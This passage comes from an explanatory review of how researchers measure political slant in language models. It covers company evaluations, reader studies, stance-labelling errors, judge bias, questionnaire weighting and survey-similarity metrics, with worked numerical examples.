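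The direction of the changes varied more than their frequency. A version of DeepSeek-R1 turned right-wing speakers into left-wing ones in 67 per cent of its altered quotations. GPT-4o did so in 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that errors without a political direction would produce. The label "altered" depends only on whether the speaker's side matches the quotation's side, so an article that gave one person's words to another could count as altered. Such a mix-up would also mislead readers, but it is not evidence of a political leaning.

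All seven models altered explicit statements more often than implicit ones. Yoo and Shin suggest that ambiguous statements may encourage more balanced interpretations. Alternatively, GPT-4o, which labelled the articles, may have detected reversals more easily when the original contained "I support the charge" than when it only hinted at support. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people, but that check used 150 articles, all about immigration and all by one model.

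The slant of the articles as a whole is harder to interpret than the quotations. Even when the statements were split evenly between left and right, only 11 per cent of articles on average were neutral. But the prompt described the model as a journalist who had no obligation to be neutral and could take any position. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt did not cause the slant, because the articles were not evenly divided between left, neutral and right, and the models differed from one another. Neither result rules out an effect of the prompt, since both are compatible with an instruction that made every model less neutral. Yoo and Shin acknowledge that a different role might have produced different articles.

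Chatbots that search the web also choose which sources to rely on. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a test by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Ninety per cent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. The 90 per cent figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the answers were slanted.

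The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, while Grok's mostly favoured the right. All four chatbots also routinely relied on foreign state-owned media. If a chatbot repeats a state broadcaster's claim without naming the broadcaster, a government's position can look like fact.

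### How OpenAI measures bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five types, which it calls axes. The table illustrates each with an invented answer to a user's question, "Why is the city punishing drivers?"

| Type of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Personal political expression | "I think the charge is unfair." |
| Asymmetric coverage | The answer describes the closed shops and omits the fall in traffic. |
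| User escalation | "Drivers should be furious about this shameless cash grab." |
| User invalidation | "Your so-called 'punishment' is a routine traffic measure." |
| Political refusal | "I can't discuss local politics." |

Personal political expression means the model presents a political opinion as its own. Asymmetric coverage means it stresses one side or leaves another out when several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for a one-sided answer. An answer can have either problem without the other. For example, the model might say "I think the charge is fair" and then explain both sides thoroughly, or it might give no opinion and report only the closures.

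The test has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, uneven coverage or escalation. Charged liberal prompts affected the models more than charged conservative ones did.

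The prompts for a topic sometimes differ in content as well as tone, which makes the effect of tone harder to isolate. In one published set, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", while a conservative one is about why the media opposes having children young. The scale also doesn't show whether an answer leans left or right, so equally biased answers from either side can get the same score.

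OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. For example, if one response in 200 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 2 per cent of the political ones.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated in October, mentions the test but gives no new scores.

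### How Anthropic measures even-handedness

Anthropic's test compares two answers instead of judging one. It gives a model a pair of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A second model then judges three things:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
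- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

The test does not score personal opinions separately, although some of its 1,350 pairs include questions such as "would you support" a policy. It also treats uneven coverage differently from OpenAI's test. A model that writes two equally good essays about the charge, one entirely for it and one entirely against, deserves a high score for even-handedness because it has treated both users alike, even though each essay covers only one side. The test would also miss a model's default stance if the model treated such pairs equally but favoured the charge whenever a user asked about it neutrally.

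Anthropic published these even-handedness scores in November 2025. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company adds to every conversation.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

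Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic says system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so ChatGPT might have done better. Gemini scored highest even though it had no such instructions.

Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46 per cent of its answers and refused 5 per cent of requests. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the other side in 35 per cent of its answers and refused 3 per cent of requests. Anthropic first published the 35 per cent figure as 28 per cent and corrected it 11 days later.

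Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 judged a sample, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while people in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. Models can agree and still be wrong, since they may share a blind spot. The two judges also applied the criteria differently in some cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. The gap between the two judges was largest for Llama 4.

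Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. These are about the same as the 2025 results, and because they are so close to the maximum, the test is of little use for comparing good models.

### What readers perceive as slanted

Company tests rely on models as judges, but Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked readers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes their study, in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

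Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies, so the result is unlikely to come only from Republicans' distrust of technology companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's models, including Grok, had the second strongest. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were not statistically distinguishable from neutral.

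When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers rated the answer as left-leaning. But the answer openly favoured abolition, so the rating doesn't show that readers noticed these omissions.

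When the researchers then told models to be neutral, readers found the new answers less biased, rated their quality higher and trusted them more. These answers more often contained words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful", and this wording may have influenced readers as much as the arguments did. An answer could use such words and still be one-sided, for example by calling the charge on cars "a complex issue" but mentioning only the shops that closed.

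Hall accepts that perceptions are an imperfect measure, because readers can mistake a correct statement for a biased one. Neutrality can also favour the status quo. For example, an answer that recommends "careful consideration" before any change may please supporters of the current law more than people who want to repeal it.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asks readers whether they approve of an answer, and treats the answer as neutral if both sides approve of it. The researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit users, collected 1,600 answers from leading models, and obtained 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people. By default, every model except Grok got higher average approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. Approval was significantly lower when the prompt used charged language.

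Approval and perceived slant can give different results. If 80 per cent of liberals and 60 per cent of conservatives approve of an answer, it leans liberal judged by the difference in approval, yet most conservatives find it acceptable. A reader may also approve of an answer because it is clear, or disapprove because it is too long.

Grok's result differs from that of the 2025 study, in which readers saw xAI's models as clearly left-leaning. The difference fits the Swedish writing tests, where Grok's texts were more conservative than those of other models on migration and crime. But the two studies of readers used different questions and measures, so they don't show how much Grok changed. Even in the 2026 study, its answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

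### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The topics included taxes on the wealthy, single-payer healthcare, the death penalty, trans rights, and whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory.

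The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The last column gives the total for the two kinds of one-sided answer.

| Chatbot | Only left | Only right | Both sides | One-sided in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer | The rest | More than 80% |
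| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 77% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 30. If the test had 30 questions, one answer would change a score by more than three points, so small differences between chatbots would mean little. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is much too large to explain this way.

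Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced, but they are balanced in different ways. Grok's one-sided answers nearly cancel out across the whole test, with 40 per cent on the left and 33 per cent on the right. A user who asks only one question would still have a 73 per cent chance of getting a one-sided answer from Grok, compared with 43 per cent from Claude and 7 per cent from Gemini.

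Gemini was also the only chatbot to argue in favor of conquering territory, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so presenting both sides isn't always better. The same objection could apply to left-leaning positions on other questions. Whether an omission counts as bias depends on whether the missing argument should have been included.

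Anthropic and the Post tested different things. Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test in April, and the next version, Opus 4.8, gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers to the Post. These results are compatible, because a model can write equally good arguments for either side on request and still present only one side when it answers a question. OpenAI's estimate of less than 0.01 per cent is also compatible with the Post's 80 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI counted ordinary ChatGPT traffic from when ChatGPT ran older models, whereas the Post asked only political questions.

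### Whether slanted text changes people's minds

Whether readers notice a slant does not show whether it changed their opinions. To measure persuasion, researchers have to ask people for their opinions after they have used a slanted model, and compare the answers with those of people who did not use one. Two studies did this with writing assistants.

In *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side by design. People who used the assistant wrote posts closer to the side it favoured, and their answers to a survey afterwards also moved in that direction.

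The change in the posts is less surprising, because people may accept a suggestion to save time. The survey matters more, since participants answered it without the assistant. But they answered soon after writing, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasted.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended the method to political and social issues, including the death penalty, and again found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about this before or after they wrote did not remove the effect. Similar arguments had less influence when people read them as a fixed text, so part of the effect seems to come from writing with the assistant.

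Neither study isolates the effect of a single device, such as selection or quotation, because a biased suggestion can state an opinion openly or combine several devices. To separate them, researchers could give each reader one of several versions of the news item about the charge, then ask whether the item was fair and what they think of the charge. If the version without the traffic figure changed opinions as much as the one with "driver tax", but fewer readers called it unfair, that would be evidence that omission can persuade people without their noticing.

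## Labelling the stance of a generated text

Tests of generated text depend on the model or person that assigns the stance labels. If labelling errors affect one side more than the other, they can look like a political leaning in the model that wrote the texts.

### Target, scale and instructions

A stance label has to specify its target, because a text can support one thing and oppose another. For example, "Ortiz is right to charge drivers, but nine euros is far too much" supports the charge but opposes its price.

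The researcher usually knows the target of a generated text because the prompt named it. For other material, such as forum posts, a model can extract the target and the stance together. The prompt in *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) asks for the topic of a tweet in a few words, then for a stance label (in favour, against or none). Mistakes about the target can cause mistakes about the stance. When the researchers gave an older classifier the wrong target, its score fell from 42 to 26 out of 100 in one comparison and from 35 to 24 in another. Newer models seem to do both steps well. In *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction* (2026), the best models performed about as well as highly trained people on 1,084 Reddit posts with 138 targets.

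The next choice is the scale. The table gives the numbers and instructions behind the IssueBench labels, with invented examples:

| Label | Instruction to the labeller | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Only the positive side, with no opposing argument | "The charge has cleared the air and freed the buses." |
| 2, mostly pro | About 90 per cent positive, with a small mention of the other side | The same, plus "although some shops have struggled" |
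| 3, neutral | Neutral description, or a rough balance | "Doctors welcome the cleaner air, and shopkeepers fear for trade." |
| 4, mostly con | About 90 per cent negative, with a small mention of the other side | "The charge is ruining the high street, though the air is cleaner." |
| 5, only con | Only the negative side, with no opposing argument | "The charge is ruining the high street." |
| Refusal | The text declines to engage with the issue | "I can't write about this policy." |

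An essay with three arguments for the charge and one against has no obvious place on this scale. It is less than 90 per cent positive, but under the instructions a text with a clear tendency is not neutral. Chalkidis lowered the threshold for "mostly" from 90 to 75 per cent so that such texts would not be labelled neutral. Two studies that both use "the IssueBench scale" can therefore count different texts as neutral.

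The instructions also contain an error, at least as the paper prints them. The passage about "mostly con" ends by calling such a text a core example of "2", the number for "mostly pro". Chalkidis's version has the right number.

### Checking the labels against people's

To test possible labellers, Röttger and colleagues had two team members label 500 texts by hand. The two disagreed on only 14, and a third member settled those. The team tried 13 language models with eight versions of the instructions. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with a macro F1 of 0.77.

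Macro F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. For each label, precision is the share of texts with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of texts deserving the label that receive it. The F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Of the 500 texts, 137 were "only pro" and 56 were "mostly con", but both labels' scores have the same one-sixth weight in the average.

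When the researchers merged "only" with "mostly" on each side, the score rose to 0.88. Since Llama almost never mixed up the two sides, the error in the instructions probably did little harm. Results about which side a text takes are therefore more reliable than results about whether it includes a reservation.

The wording of the instructions mattered a lot. The same Llama model scored only 0.62 with the worst version. The effect was smaller in *Whose Side Are You On?*, a study of Reddit comments about the war in Gaza that shares its main title with the benchmark of politicians' posts. GPT-4o mini labelled 84 per cent of 1,057 comments correctly with a simple prompt and 87 per cent with a carefully written one.

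The score of 0.77 is probably a little too high. Röttger and colleagues used the same 500 texts to choose the best of 104 combinations of model and instructions and to score it, so it may have scored well partly by luck. Scoring it on a separate set of labelled texts would have given a fairer figure.

Validation sometimes shows that a method doesn't work. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) first used a ready-made classifier from earlier research, but the classifier performed poorly against the paper's hand labels. The paper then trained a replacement on 1,320 answers from its own models.

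### How an error creates a leaning

Suppose a model writes 100 texts about the charge: 30 pro, 30 con and 40 neutral. Its con texts are explicit ("The charge is a disaster"), while its pro texts are implicit ("Traffic fell by a fifth after the charge began"). The labeller reads a fifth of the pro texts as neutral and makes no other mistakes. A confusion matrix shows how many texts with each true stance receive each label:

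| True stance | Labelled pro | Labelled neutral | Labelled con | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Neutral | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Con | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 46 | 30 | 100 |

The model does not lean against the charge, but a researcher who sees only the bottom row, with 24 per cent pro, 46 per cent neutral and 30 per cent con, may conclude that it does. The labeller's macro F1 is 0.94 (0.89 for pro, 0.93 for neutral and 1 for con), so even a labeller with a high score can produce a leaning that the model doesn't have.

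The matrix can correct the totals. If *t* is the true share of each stance, the measured shares are:

- Measured pro = 0.8 × *t*(pro)
- Measured neutral = *t*(neutral) + 0.2 × *t*(pro)
- Measured con = *t*(con)

Working backwards gives a true pro share of 24 / 0.8 = 30 per cent and a true neutral share of 46 − 0.2 × 30 = 40 per cent. If there are errors in every cell, the researcher solves three slightly longer equations in the same way.

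The 0.8 is an estimate from a sample that people labelled by hand. If the sample contains 50 pro texts and the labeller gets 40 right, the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the corrected pro share could be anywhere from 26 to 35 per cent. With 500 pro texts in the sample, the range narrows to about 29 to 31 per cent.

The correction also assumes that the labeller makes the same errors on new texts as on the sample. If support is implicit in one model's texts and explicit in another's, the researcher needs a separate matrix for each model. Otherwise the correction can itself create a difference between the models.

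In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) found a much larger shift towards neutral in real data. Three open models labelled 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5 per cent were against it according to the dataset's reference labels. Zephyr labelled 28 per cent as against, and Mistral and Qwen 44 per cent each. Many of the "against" tweets they missed were labelled "none" instead. Kotte tried four kinds of instructions, including one that allowed brief reasoning, but the best result was only 54 per cent. These models are old and have 7 billion parameters, so current ones may do better.

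Correct totals can also be misleading. On a hate speech task, Zephyr labelled 43.0 per cent of tweets as hateful, which matched the true share exactly. But it missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the rest, and the two errors cancelled out. Its labels would have been poor data for studying individual tweets, or a group with a different mix of tweets.

### Implicit opinions

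Two careful labellers can disagree about the sentence "Traffic fell by a fifth after the charge began". One may call it neutral because it describes a fact, while the other may call it "only pro" because it mentions only a benefit. IssueBench's instructions could support either label, since they cover both neutral descriptions and texts that highlight one side. Explicit opinions cause fewer such disputes because the labeller can point to a word like "disaster".

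Aldayel, Alokaili and Alahmadi (2024), in *Covert Bias*, compared the two kinds of wording directly. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B detect hate speech and label stances in texts about women and religion. The table shows macro F1 without any extra training:

| Task | Topic | Model | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Misogyny | Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| | | Mistral | 0.65 | 0.50 |
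| | Religious bigotry | Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| | | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Stance | Misogyny | Llama 2 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| | | Mistral | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| | Religious bigotry | Llama 2 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| | | Mistral | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The models always did worse on implicit than on explicit hate speech, while their stance results were mixed. But besides their wording, the explicit and implicit texts differed in the proportion that were hateful. The researchers also trained versions of the models only on hateful texts, and these versions labelled everything as hateful. Their scores imply that about 95 per cent of the explicit texts were hateful, compared with about half of the implicit ones. A model that labels texts as hateful too readily will therefore make more mistakes on the implicit set, even if it understands implicit language well.

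Mistral's two hate speech scores for misogyny also seem to be in the wrong columns. The 0.50 combines separate scores of 0.97 for hateful texts and 0.03 for the rest, which are possible only if nearly all the texts are hateful. The stance sets have a similar problem, since texts against the target seem to be rare in some and common in others. *Covert Bias* is therefore good evidence that two small models labelled both explicit and implicit opinions poorly, but weak evidence that implicit wording was the cause. For a cleaner test, people could rewrite each explicit text as an implicit one with the same stance.

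Training on implicit examples may help. In *EMBRACE*, Aldayel and Alokaili trained classifiers to tell whether a reply in a conversation agreed or disagreed with the user, and varied the proportion of implicit opinions in the training data. Mistral did best with the highest proportion, reaching a macro F1 of 0.944. However, the researchers removed neutral replies from this test, so the classifiers could only answer "agree" or "disagree" and couldn't make the error in the worked example, where an implicit opinion is mistaken for a neutral text.

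### Scores and averages

A model can place a text on a continuous scale instead of choosing a label. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave models such as GPT-4 one tweet or sentence at a time. They asked for a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the text had no political content. To place a senator or a party manifesto, they averaged the scores that a single model gave to the senator's tweets or the manifesto's sentences.

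They checked the results against people's ratings of 899 tweets by members of Congress, senators' votes, expert coding of 18 British manifestos, and readers' ratings of 36 speeches in the European Parliament. The best models' results correlated with these benchmarks at above 0.90. Scoring the tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

A high correlation does not show that the midpoint is right. If people rate three essays at 40, 50 and 60 and a model rates them at 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is 1, but the model has placed the balanced essay on the left. This error matters little for ranking senators, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a chatbot's essays lean at all.

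Scoring sentence by sentence also suits manifestos better than texts that imply a stance through their choice of facts. On its own, "Four shops on the high street closed" might well get "NA" and be left out of the average. Le Mens and Gallego found that scoring whole manifestos at once gave worse results, but that doesn't show which approach is better for implicit texts. They advise researchers to validate the method again for each new use.

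As with stated opinions, an average can hide a split. On the scale from 1 to 5, a model that writes only neutral texts averages 3, and so does one that writes half "only pro" and half "only con" texts. The share of texts with each label shows the difference, as does the standard deviation, which is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

### Judges with leanings of their own

Researchers often call a model that labels other models' output a judge. A judge may have political leanings, and Chalkidis argues that these are inseparable from its labels. There is some older evidence for this in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024), which found that emotional wording skewed models' stance labels, as did some targets, such as legal abortion and Donald Trump.

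Chalkidis used the majority vote of three judges, one each from China, the European Union and the United States. The Chinese judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed most from the other two. Even so, using it alone would have moved the average results by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.32 at most. The true difference may be a little larger, because DeepSeek's own votes helped decide the majority. But some of the leanings Chalkidis measured were well over 1 point, so DeepSeek's deviation can't account for them.

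How much the choice of judge matters depends on the measure used. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed one politically loaded term in a question and measured how far this moved the stance of written answers from seven open-weight models. Three judges scored the same answers. The average movement barely depended on the judge, but the share of answers that switched sides ranged from 8 per cent with one judge to 21 per cent with another. When many answers are near the middle, a slightly stricter judge moves a lot of them across the midpoint. Counts of default stances, which use a threshold of 50 per cent, could be sensitive in the same way.

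The three judges agreed on whether an answer was pro, neutral or con in 70 to 78 per cent of cases for the open-weight models, but in only 40 to 58 per cent for three commercial models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. People also scored 200 of the answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the judges' median. All 200 came from open-weight models, so this check left out the commercial models' answers, on which the judges disagreed most. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) chose its hardest cases for checking and found a correlation of 0.63 between people's scores and the average of three judges' scores.

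Judges can also favour their own writing. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a Cohere model rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other judges did, while a Gemini model rated its own texts almost the same as the other judges did. The simplest precaution is to choose judges from companies whose models are not being tested.

A panel of judges does not solve the problem if they all err in the same direction. *PoliticsBench* picked three judges with different leanings and had them score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text, with positive scores meaning left. The averages were 50, −62 and 16. The judges agreed closely that the balanced text was somewhat left of centre. Either they shared a bias or the text wasn't quite balanced, and it is impossible to tell which from only one such text. A stronger test would use many pairs of texts that argue for and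 against the same policy, with people of different politics confirming that both sides are equally forceful. If a judge labels the texts in favour "only pro" but often labels their counterparts "mostly con", the judge is probably biased.

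## Placing models on fixed scales and against surveys and parties

A label such as "mostly con" describes one text's position on one issue. To call a model left-wing, or closer to one country's public than to another's, a researcher needs a scale and something to compare the model with. Many studies take both from research on people, using the axes of a political questionnaire, the answers to an opinion poll, or the recorded positions of parties.

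### How a questionnaire sets its centre

A questionnaire turns answers into a position by multiplying each answer by a weight and adding up the results:

Position = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *a* is an answer, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and *w* is the weight of the proposition. The weight is positive if agreement counts as right-wing and negative if it counts as left-wing, so zero is the centre. The table shows one model's answers to four invented propositions, scored in two ways. Version A treats the charge on cars as a market price for scarce road space, while version B treats it as mostly an environmental matter and gives it less weight.

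| "The city should…" | Answer | Weight in A | Score in A | Weight in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cap rents | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| cut business taxes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| sell its public housing | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| charge cars | +2 | +1 | +2 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Position | | | +1 | | −0.5 |

The model is right of centre in version A and left of centre in version B, although none of its answers changed. The model would score −3 if the designers saw the charge as state interference with drivers and gave it a weight of −1, and −1 if they dropped the proposition. These choices determine where the centre falls, and it matches the average voter only if the designers check it against voters.

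The Political Compass Test works in this way, but its publishers don't disclose the weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and fitting a formula to the resulting positions. On 50 sets that they kept out of the fitting, the formula was typically off by 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to +10. Eighteen of the 62 propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one, about preventing monopolies, has no effect. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the position by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one.

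The weights also show where respondents land if they ignore the statements' content. Random answers average (0, 0), the centre, but strongly disagreeing with everything gives about (0, +4.4), well into the authoritarian half. The other three options must therefore shift scores towards the libertarian end on balance. A model that agrees with most statements would probably score as libertarian but not left-wing, so a habit of agreeing could explain only the libertarian part of the libertarian-left result that many studies report.

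Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They reversed the options and their letters and averaged the results, which cancels a preference for a particular letter or position but not a habit of agreeing. Most of the models still leaned libertarian-left. The smallest scored at the centre, but a model whose answers didn't depend on the propositions would get exactly the same score, so a position near (0, 0) can mean either moderate views or no consistent answers.

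### Comparing a model with the public

Models can be compared with survey answers without defining a centre. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probabilities that nine models assigned to the answer letters and compared them with the shares of people who chose each answer.

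*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended this to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers gave the questions to one of Anthropic's models.

The two studies measure the gap between two sets of shares differently. The table shows invented answers to "The city should charge cars". Each running total adds up the shares so far.

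| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Public | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model, running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Public, running total | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Gap between running totals | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. If each set of shares is a row of four piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it moves. When neighbouring options are one step apart, this equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals, *F*:

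W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |*F*ₚ(*k*) − *F*_q(*k*)| = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.5

The largest possible distance with four options is 3, when everyone in one group strongly agrees and everyone in the other strongly disagrees. Dividing by this maximum gives the similarity:

1 − 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.83

Durmus and colleagues used a measure that starts from the average of the two distributions, *M*. In the example, *M* is (0.2, 0.25, 0.35, 0.2). The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from *M* and takes the mean:

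JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

For the model, the sum is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.2), or about 0.093. The sum for the public is also about 0.093, so the divergence is 0.093 bits. It would be 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses "JSD" for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but *CultureBank* (2024), which follows the GlobalOpinionQA procedure, uses it for the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. In the example, the distance is about 0.30, so the answers are 70 per cent similar by *CultureBank*'s measure, compared with 83 per cent by the other study's.

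Only the Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. Suppose everyone in the public strongly agrees, one model always answers "agree", and another always answers "strongly disagree". The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 for both models, because neither ever gives the public's answer. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. The Jensen-Shannon formula compares the model's and the public's shares for each option separately, so reordering the options wouldn't change the result.

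That makes it suitable for questions whose options have no order, such as which country is the greatest threat. A weakness of the Wasserstein distance is that it usually treats all steps as equal. Moving from "agree" to "disagree" counts the same as moving from "strongly agree" to "agree", although only the first switches sides.

### What similarity to the public means

By the Wasserstein measure, all 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

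Post-training appeared to move OpenAI's models towards liberals, but it also reduced the variety of their answers. The post-trained text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, with a similarity of 0.72, and furthest from the very conservative, at 0.66. Davinci, which had no post-training, scored higher with the same liberals, at 0.77. Text-davinci-003 matched the most common liberal answer, but it typically gave one option a probability above 99 per cent, whereas real liberals disagree with one another.

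A high score can be just as misleading. In the worked example, a model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have a similarity of 0.93, well above the 0.83 of the model that prefers "disagree". This may explain why ada, a small early model, matched each of the five ideological groups in OpinionQA better than any other model. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as members of particular groups, all except ada moved somewhat closer to those groups. They advise against treating similarity as a target, partly because a model that matched the public perfectly would also match its prejudices.

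On GlobalOpinionQA, the answers of Anthropic's model were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. This model too put more of its probability on a single answer than people did. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.4 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer, the model's answers moved closer to Russian opinion overall, but sometimes caricatured it. For example, the model gave a probability of 74 per cent to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31 per cent of Russians chose. Translating the questions into Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to Russians' than to Americans'.

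Later research found a similar geographic pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises results in which models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Using the target country's language improved the match modestly.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when they share a dataset. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) ran one test on 969 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and another on 560, and warns that its figures from the first are not comparable with other studies' results. As a useful precaution, *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, calculates the Wasserstein distance alongside the Jensen-Shannon divergence and another measure that ignores order.

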